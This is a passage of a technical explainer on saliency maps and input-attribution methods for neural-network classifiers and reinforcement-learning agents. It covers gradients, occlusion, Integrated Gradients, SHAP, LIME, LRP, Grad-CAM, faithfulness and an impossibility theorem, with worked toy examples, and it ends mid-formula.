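# Saliency Maps as Explanations of Neural Network Decisions and of Agent Behaviour

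## Classifiers, agents and what it means to explain them

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an input contributed most to one output of a neural network. For a photograph, it is usually a heat map in which the most influential pixels are brightest. For a sentence, it shades the words. Researchers make these maps because a network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it labelled a photograph "dog" or a comment "hateful". They have made maps for classifiers of images and text, and also for programs that play games or carry out tasks over many steps. It is much less clear what a map can explain about these programs than about classifiers.

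### From an input to a list of scores

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, multiplies, adds and transforms them in successive layers, and outputs a short list of scores. Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. After that, the same input gives the same scores until someone retrains the network.

A classifier is a system that assigns a category to an input, which is how Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe classification; their examples include recognising faces, sorting mail and grading homework. Take a classifier that screens online comments for hate speech. Software cuts the comment into words or fragments of words and turns each into numbers. The network then computes one score for "hateful" and one for "not hateful". If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, a standard formula called softmax converts them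 into probabilities:

P(hateful) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.82

A classifier that labels comments "hateful" or "not hateful" computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The image network in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had 1,000 outputs, one for each class of object. An explanation has to focus on one of these numbers, and it matters whether that number is a score or a probability, since the probability of "hateful" can rise simply because the score for "not hateful" fell. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores when they generated images typical of a class.

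An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, acts and observes the result. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents of the same design on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agents beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers had until then widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful.

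The input to the Atari network is the last four screens, each converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers in all. It includes four screens because a single one would not show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs one number for each action the game allows, and games allow between 4 and 18 actions. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except that during training it makes some moves at random so that it tries things it would otherwise never try.

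### What an agent's scores mean

The agent's network outputs numbers for joystick moves as a classifier does for labels, but the numbers mean something different. Defining them requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the method by which such an agent improves through trial and error.

After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. In the Atari games it is the change in the game score. (During training Mnih and colleagues cut every gain to +1 and every loss to −1, so the network could not tell a large gain from a small one.) What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the game, with later rewards counting for less:

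Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a point due in ten steps counts for about 0.35 of a point now, and a point due in fifty steps for about 0.005.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. It may name one action for each situation or, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also allows, give each action a probability. The Q-value of an action is the expected future reward: the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The numbers that come out of the Atari network are estimates of Q-values under the best possible policy, and those obey a simple relation known as the Bellman equation:

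Q(s, a) = the expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose γ is 0.9. Moving left gives no immediate reward but leads to a situation whose best action has a Q-value of 5, so the Q-value of moving left is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Moving right gives an immediate reward of 1 but leads to a situation whose best action has a Q-value of 3, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The agent therefore moves left. Training gradually adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to satisfying this equation.

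A hate-speech classifier usually learns from comments that people have already labelled. The agent has no such labels, and the reward for a good move may come thousands of steps later. The agent's moves also partly determine what appears on its screen next, whereas the label a classifier gives one comment does not affect which comment it receives next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations, actions and results in one run. For an agent built on a language model, a trace is the log of the trajectory, including the model's written reasoning and its calls to tools such as a search engine.

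### Where the term "saliency map" comes from

The term "saliency map" comes from the study of human vision. In *Selecting One Among the Many*, an MIT memo, Koch and Ullman (1984) proposed how the visual system selects the next place in a scene for closer analysis. In their model, separate maps register simple properties such as colour, orientation and direction of movement across the whole visual field at once, and each map signals how much a place differs from its surroundings. A red blob is therefore much more conspicuous among green blobs than among other red ones. A further map, the saliency map, combines these signals into a single measure of conspicuity, and attention goes to the most conspicuous place. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) turned this proposal into a working program. It computed 42 feature maps from a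 colour photograph, merged them into one number per location, and moved a simulated focus of attention from peak to peak, starting in one photograph with an orange telephone box.

By then the term had a second use. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) had proposed the saliency map as a way to understand and visualise neural networks, and applied it to PET scans. Simonyan and colleagues later defined it for image classifiers as a ranking of an image's pixels by their influence on the network's score for a given class.

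This is a different quantity from conspicuity. In the model of Itti and colleagues, a photograph has one saliency map, computed without a trained classifier. In the later sense, the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "bicycle", and both may change if someone retrains the network. A dull grey patch can rank highest because the class score depends on it, while the orange telephone box has no effect on the score. Both senses are still in use, and the later one has several names. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature attribution", among others. Input attribution is a convenient name for all methods that score each part of an input for its contribution to one output of a model. A saliency map shows these scores as highlighting over the image or text.

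### What an explanation can be an answer to

People who ask why a system did something may want different kinds of answer. Suppose the classifier has labelled the harmless comment "Muslims are moving in next door" as hateful, and an agent has just moved left in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The answers below are invented, but each is the right kind of answer to its question.

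| Question | Comment classifier | Breakout agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input mattered to this output? | "Muslims" contributed most to the "hateful" score. | The pixels around the ball contributed most to the Q-value of "left". |
| What change would have altered the output? | With "students" in place of "Muslims", the label would have been "not hateful". | With the ball further to the right, the agent would have moved right. |
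| What does the system do in general? | It labels most comments that name a religious group as hateful. | It follows the ball closely and drifts to the left edge between returns. |
| What is the agent trying to achieve? | Does not arise: the classifier returns a label and stops. | It is clearing a gap at the left so that the ball can get behind the wall. |

Input attribution addresses only the question in the top row. A high score for "Muslims" does not show which other word would have changed the label, or whether the same word would weigh as much in the next comment. A counterfactual explanation describes what the system would have done if something had been different. Saulières, who surveyed more than 250 papers, notes that such explanations are under-represented in work on agents. Knowing the reward does not answer the question in the bottom row. In Breakout the reward is points, but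 the question is what this particular run of moves was for.

A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, and a global explanation describes how the system behaves across inputs. For an agent, a local explanation accounts for one choice of action and a global one describes the whole policy. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment. This has no close counterpart for a classifier that handles each comment separately. A saliency map is a local explanation. Someone who has looked at fifty of them may generalise about how the system behaves, but the maps themselves do not contain that generalisation.

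Explanations can also be either intrinsic or post-hoc. An intrinsic explanation comes from a system whose form people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, for a system not built to be readable. Among methods that produce a readable policy, Saulières counts 54 works that learn one from the start and 34 that fit a surrogate, a simpler second model that imitates the opaque one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a system's built-in readability is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others in many language networks. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

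### Faithful and plausible explanations

A saliency map for an ordinary network is post-hoc, so it can be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that people readily confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drives the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful.

They illustrate the gap with a fictional system that explains a text model by shading words. The system shades random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong, so the shading has no connection with how the model reached its answer. But a shaded "terrible" in a film review looks like a good reason for the label "negative". Users will trust the answers with sensible-looking shading, distrust the ones with shaded commas, and make better decisions as a result.

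So neither a reader's approval nor a reader's improved performance is evidence that a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgement altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Checking a map against the words a person would have picked is no better, because the model may have used other words. A faithful map can look absurd. If a network has learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, a faithful map highlights the tag and not the horse.

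Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a separate record of the model's "reasoning" to compare the map with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rest on a few assumptions, usually unstated. One is that two models which always give the same answers must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. This seems doubtful, since two pupils can reach the same sums by different routes. Another is that a model treats similar inputs similarly, so a method is less faithful if its explanations change a great deal when the input and output hardly change. Tests made for heat maps rely on the assumptions that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, so erasing the highlighted words should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption of independence, and phrases such as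 "not bad" give reason for caution, because neither word has a fixed contribution of its own.

They expected no method to pass such tests on every input, and asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

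Non-experts, meaning people without training in AI, are the least able to notice an unfaithful explanation. A radiologist, a content moderator and a champion player of the game are all non-experts, however well they know the task, unless they have also studied how such systems work. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it carries legal consequences. They also cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too much. Any reader of an explanation forms a mental model, a personal understanding of how the system works, and uses it to predict what the system will do next.

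## How saliency maps are computed

Some input attribution methods change the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. Others use values from inside the network. Because they measure different things, two methods can give the same word in the same sentence quite different scores without either being wrong.

A toy classifier is small enough to show this by hand. It has two inputs: g is 1 if a comment names a social group and 0 if it does not, and d is 1 if the comment contains a derogatory word and 0 if it does not. The "hateful" score is

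s = 0.5g + d + 3gd

A group name alone scores 0.5, a derogatory word alone scores 1, and a comment with both scores 4.5. The extra 3 comes from an interaction term that applies only when both words are present, roughly as an insult is worse when it is aimed at a group. Without that term, the natural saliency scores would be 0.5 for the group name and 1 for the derogatory word. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that several of the main methods give identical scores when a network is linear, meaning that each input adds its own amount regardless of the others. Most networks are not linear, and a list with one number per word has no separate entry for an interaction, so the methods differ in how they account for the 3.

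### Gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to one input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. After a forward pass, which runs the network from input to output, software computes the gradients for all inputs together in a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, so every deep-learning library includes it.

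Simonyan and colleagues took a linear model as their starting point, because there the size of a pixel's weight shows directly how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w. A pixel in a colour image has three entries, one per colour channel, and its saliency is the largest of their absolute values. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. Ancona and colleagues point out that discarding the sign means the map no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

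In the toy classifier, the gradient for g is 0.5 + 3d and the gradient for d is 1 + 3g. This treats g and d as continuous, like the numbers that represent a word inside a real network. For a comment with both words, the gradients are 3.5 for g and 4 for d.

A rate of change is not yet a contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments that grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $105,000 from the first and only $10,000 from the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these amounts, and the resulting method is called gradient × input:

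score of input i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. A text network represents each word as a vector, and the word's score is the sum of these products over the vector's entries. In the toy comment both inputs equal 1, so the scores remain 3.5 and 4.

Both methods can fail completely where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and the only input gets no credit for the output. Something similar can happen with a comment so full of insults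 that changing any one of them slightly doesn't affect the score.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes or masks one part of the input and measures how far the score falls:

score of part i = S(x) − S(x without i)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, lettering on the car produced the strongest response in one of the network's later layers, but the classification depended most on a wheel.

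Removing the group name from the toy comment lowers the score by 3.5, from 4.5 to 1. Removing the derogatory word lowers it by 4, to 0.5. These drops match the gradients only because the toy score is linear in g when d is fixed, and linear in d when g is fixed. In a network with flat stretches and bends, the two methods give different scores. In the example with f above, occlusion gives x a score of 1.

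The size of the removed part also matters. When Ancona and colleagues made maps using grey squares of several sizes, only the larger squares highlighted the main subject. Small parts can be redundant, so removing any one of them has little effect. To test this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, they removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. At first, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the score faster. After about twenty pixels, the ranking from Integrated Gradients, the method described next, had the larger effect. Occlusion had missed pixels that mattered jointly because it measured each pixel alone.

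To remove a word from text, the user has to choose whether to delete it or replace it with a mask symbol or a vector of zeros. A variant called Sampling and Occlusion also changes the words around the removed one.

### Dividing the score: Integrated Gradients

The scores 3.5 and 4 add up to 7.5, although the comment scores only 4.5. The extra 3 is the interaction term, which is counted twice because removing either word removes all of it. The scores correctly describe what each removal would do, but they don't divide the 4.5 between the two words.

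Integrated Gradients produces such a division. It compares the input with a reference input x′, such as a black image or a blank text, and moves from the reference to the actual input in a straight line, collecting gradients on the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from a set of axioms and claimed that it was the only method that satisfied them. Counterexamples to that claim led Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) to justify the method from other sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

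For the toy comment with a blank reference, g and d both equal α at each point on the line. The gradient for g is 0.5 + 3α, which averages 2 between α = 0 and α = 1. The gradient for d is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5. The two scores add to 4.5, and each word receives half of the interaction. The method also works for the levelled-off function f. As x goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the score of x is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

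Software approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. With ten steps, the toy scores are 2.15 and 2.65, which add up to 4.8 instead of 4.5. With a hundred steps, they add up to 4.53. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum each time. When they applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required, "how many" scored highly for a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" scored highly for a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of an accident in the training data.

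### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a classifier, the players are the parts of the input. To compute the values, one adds the parts to an empty input one at a time, measures how much the score rises with each addition, and averages each part's contribution over all possible orders.

The toy comment allows two orders. If the group name comes first, it adds 0.5 and the derogatory word then adds 4. If the derogatory word comes first, it adds 1 and the group name then adds 3.5. The averages are 2 for the group name and 2.5 for the derogatory word, the same as with Integrated Gradients. For n parts the general formula is

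φᵢ = Σ over all sets T without i of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

where v(T) is the score when only the parts in T are present, and |T| is their number. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in T come before i.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input a half, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0 to their actual values. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

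Most networks cannot run with part of the input missing, so v(T) needs a definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines it as the model's average output given the parts that are present, and calls the resulting scores SHAP values. The software usually estimates this average by filling the gaps with values from other examples, as if the parts were independent. This is questionable for language, where it can produce sentences that nobody would write.

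### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many versions of a text with random words missing, or of an image with patches greyed out, and record the network's output for each. They then look for the weighted sum of "present" and "absent" marks that best reproduces these outputs. The fit minimises

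Σ π(z) · [ S(z) − (φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ) ]²

where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present in version z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the version and the original grows. The scores on the map are the φᵢ, and LIME keeps only a limited number of them so that people can take them in.

There are four versions of the toy comment. If all four have equal weight, the best fit gives the two words scores of 2 and 2.5. If the full comment has weight 1, each one-word version 0.5, and the blank version 0.1, the scores become 2.9 and 3.4. If the blank version has weight 0, they reach 3.5 and 4, the occlusion scores. LIME's results can therefore range from dividing the comment's score between its words to listing the effect of removing each word alone, depending on the width σ, which the user sets. Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which the same kind of fit returns Shapley values, and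 based their procedure Kernel SHAP on them.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" came from the message headers, and 99 per cent of the training posts that contained it were in the atheism group. But LIME can only explain a decision in terms of the parts into which it divides the input. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of a sepia tint, no selection of image patches will explain the label.

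### What the reference input changes

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all compare the input with an emptier or more neutral reference input, which many papers call the baseline. In the table below, the comment always contains both words and has a score of 4.5, and only the reference input changes. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in every row.

| Reference input | Its score | Group name | Derogatory word |
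|---|---|---|---|
| Blank comment | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Comment with the group name only | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Comment with the derogatory word only | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Half blank comments, half with the group name only | 0.25 on average | 1 | 3.25 |

With the second reference, the map explains why this comment scores higher than a harmless one about the same group. Both comments contain the group name, so the map gives the name a score of 0. Someone checking the classifier for bias against the group might wrongly conclude from this that the name has no effect.

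Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A low score is not enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero, and traces of the microscope would then appear in the map. For images they suggest black, although random noise would also qualify. For text they use vectors of zeros, which correspond to no actual word, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Ancona and colleagues consider zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice. The alternative is to average over a set of reference inputs, as in the last row of the table. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which proves limits on what such scores can predict, writes Integrated Gradients in this more general form.

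A blank reference also hides the effect of features that are absent from the input. The comment "Muslims are moving in next door" contains the group name (g = 1) but not the derogatory word (d = 0), and its score is 0.5. The group name gets 0.5 and the derogatory word gets 0, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in Integrated Gradients is 0 − 0, gradient × input multiplies by zero, and occlusion has nothing to remove. But the missing word is the main reason the score is low, because adding it would raise the score by 4. The plain gradient shows this effect, with a value of 4 for d. Using a reference comment that contains both words also shows it, with a value of −4 for the absence of the derogatory word.

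The same problem arises in images. A black pixel scores zero against a black reference, whether it is part of the background or part of a black letter. In Breakout, the empty black part of the screen would score zero even if the agent chose its move because the ball was not there.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also divides the output among the inputs, but it does so by working backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity of "relevance" whose total stays the same in every layer. Each unit k passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

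share of unit i = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation (output) of unit i, and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. If unit k has relevance 6 and three units in the layer below contributed 2, 2 and −1 to its input, those units receive relevance 4, 4 and −2. Negative relevance marks evidence against the class. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the procedure to text, scoring each word for or against each possible class.

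Bach and colleagues define LRP by the constraint that relevance is conserved, which many different rules satisfy. The rule above does not settle what happens when a network multiplies two quantities, as in the toy term 3gd. Splitting the relevance of a product equally gives 1.5 to each word and therefore 2 and 2.5 in total. But a different network could produce the same score for all four toy comments by computing

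s = 0.5g + d + 3·ReLU(g + d − 1)

Here the inputs to the ReLU unit are 1, 1 and the constant −1. The proportional rule assigns scores of 3.5 and 4 to the two words and −3 to the constant. These match the gradient × input scores, as Ancona and colleagues proved this form of LRP always does when ReLU is a network's only nonlinear component.

This matters for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they multiply quantities throughout. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Occlusion gives each number 24 in both cases. The paper also compares two versions of LRP on BERT, a transformer, using film reviews. The version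 that sends no relevance through the attention weights agreed better with occlusion, although the other version had performed better on different tests. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that LRP needs a rule for each type of layer, and that early versions for transformers left some layers out.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM makes coarse maps that show which region of an image supports a given class. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for small patterns and record the results in feature maps. A feature map is a grid that shows how strongly one pattern, say fur or a wheel, is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last layer that still has such grids, because its patterns are the most complex and later layers lose track of location. They compute the gradient of the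 class score with respect to every cell, and average it over each feature map to get that map's importance αₖ. The saliency map is the weighted sum, with negative values cut off:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

Suppose "fur" has an importance of 0.5 for "cat" and "wheel" has an importance of −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 for fur and 1 for wheel gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with only a wheel would have a negative sum, so it gets 0.

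In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each covered only the correct animal, whereas a gradient-based method with sharper output produced nearly the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues also drew boxes around the highlighted regions to test whether the maps could locate objects. The most probable class, its box, or both were wrong for 56.5 per cent of the images, compared with 61.1 per cent for the method of Simonyan and colleagues.

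### Attention weights

For every word, a transformer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one word's query with all the keys gives its attention weights, and the word then receives a mixture of the values in those proportions:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d here is the length of a key. The weights for each word are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as shading. They show how one layer mixed its information, but a word's contribution to "hateful" also depends on its value. Suppose a layer mixes two words whose values are single numbers. One has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, so it adds 0.08. The other has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3, so it adds 0.6, over seven times as much.

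Attention weights are also the same for every label, and they cannot mark a word as evidence against a label. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace information back to the input words. You et al. object that it still leaves out the values, the layers between the attention steps, and the connections that carry information past them. They cite earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that ignored the content of the text.

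### Access and cost

Someone who can use a classifier only through an online service can send it altered comments but cannot compute gradients. They can therefore use only occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, which are also the slowest methods.

| Method | Access | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations |
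| Occlusion | Outputs only | One forward pass per part, plus one for the original |
| LIME | Outputs only | Often thousands of forward passes |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | 2ⁿ forward passes for n parts; fewer for an estimate |
| LRP | Weights and activations, with a rule for each type of layer | One forward pass and about one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations of a convolutional layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
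| Attention weights | The weights themselves | One forward pass |

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner (2026)* computes LRP in a transformer by running an ordinary backward pass with altered rules at certain layers. Exact Shapley values take far more computation, requiring 2²⁰ forward passes, or about a million, for a twenty-word comment. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME needed about ten minutes for one image on a large network. The Atari agent's input is 28,224 numbers, so occluding them one at a time would take 28,225 forward passes to explain just one of the thousands of action choices in a game.

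## What may be inferred from a saliency map

Even when every score in a saliency map has been computed correctly, changing a part of the input with a high score may leave the output unchanged, and the model may still use a part with a score of zero. How far the scores can be trusted on these two points depends on the method, the model and the size of the change the reader has in mind.

### Two classifiers with the same map

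The toy classifier s = 0.5g + d + 3gd reacts mainly to a group name and a derogatory word appearing together. An additive classifier could instead score each word separately:

s′ = 2g + 2.5d

In the table, the attribution scores are for a hateful comment that contains both words, and the reference input is a blank comment.

| | Interacting classifier, s | Additive classifier, s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the hateful comment | 4.5 | 4.5 |
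| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values (group name, derogatory word) | 2 and 2.5 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Gradient and occlusion (group name, derogatory word) | 3.5 and 4 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Score of a neutral comment that names the group | 0.5 | 2 |
| Neutral comment flagged at a threshold of 1.5? | No | Yes |

A moderator who sees only the Integrated Gradients map of the hateful comment cannot tell whether the additive or the interacting classifier produced it, even though only the additive one flags people for merely naming the group.

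The gradient and occlusion scores do differ between the classifiers. The occlusion scores differ because removing the derogatory word leaves exactly the neutral comment, so a drop of 4 from 4.5 means the neutral comment scores 0.5. In a longer comment, removing one word would leave some other text, and the drop would not show how the classifier treats neutral comments.

### High scores and zero scores

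A model with a single feature is a counterexample to both natural interpretations. Let x be the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and let the output be f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the pixel a score of f(x) − f(0).

| Brightness x | Score | Effect of a small change |
|---|---|---|
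| 0.5 | 1 | Raising or lowering x by 0.1 lowers the output by only 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Raising x by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | Lowering x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.36 |

The pixel's score is highest where small changes to it affect the output least, and zero where they affect it most. In the middle row, the score is positive even though making the pixel brighter lowers the output.

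In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Those criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone could not establish that.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends to most models of practical interest. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs:

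Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the reference inputs

Linearity concerns models without interactions, which add up a separate function of each feature: f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). A method is linear if it gives each feature in such a model the same score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP is both complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. Occlusion is not complete, since it counted the toy comment's interaction twice.

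The theorem treats reading a map as a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves up or down by at most δ, for instance that it rises with the feature or that it falls. The reader sees only the attribution scores and uses a rule to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it does not reject the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Each probability is the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis assumed to be true.

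Now fix any input, feature, radius δ, set of reference inputs and pair of behaviours. If two assumptions hold, then for every complete and linear method, and for every rule that uses only its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Deciding by coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and always rejecting the first hypothesis achieves 0 and 1. Both methods reach the limit without using any information about the model, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

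One assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some reference inputs lie outside the interval in question, as a black reference does for a bright pixel. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Fairly small ReLU networks can do this.

The proof constructs two models with the same scores and different behaviour. Suppose a model f has a single feature, whose current value is 1 and reference value is 0, and δ is 0.2. Completeness then makes the feature's score f(1) − f(0). However f behaves between 0.8 and 1.2, a straight line can connect its value at 0.8 to any value at 0, so the score can be any number. The feature's score can therefore be zero both for a model whose output rises around 1 and for a model whose output falls there.

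The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not cover words that are simply present or absent. The two toy classifiers illustrate the same problem but are not an instance of the theorem. The theorem also describes only the worst case, and training might rarely produce the models in the proof. In one of two checks on this possibility, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They calculated that, for suitable reference inputs, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of the models.

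They also ran experiments on five tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and asked two questions about individual features: whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. To find the true answers, they varied the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and ran the network each time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method beat chance by much on the images.

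The image results are less informative about how people normally use saliency maps, because each question concerned a single pixel. A reader usually looks at a whole highlighted region, and changing one pixel in it may have almost no effect.

### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. In the toy case, one run on the neutral comment is enough to show whether the classifier flags it.

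For continuous features they calculated how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and that only changes of at least ε matter. Running the model at n random values within the range δ gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

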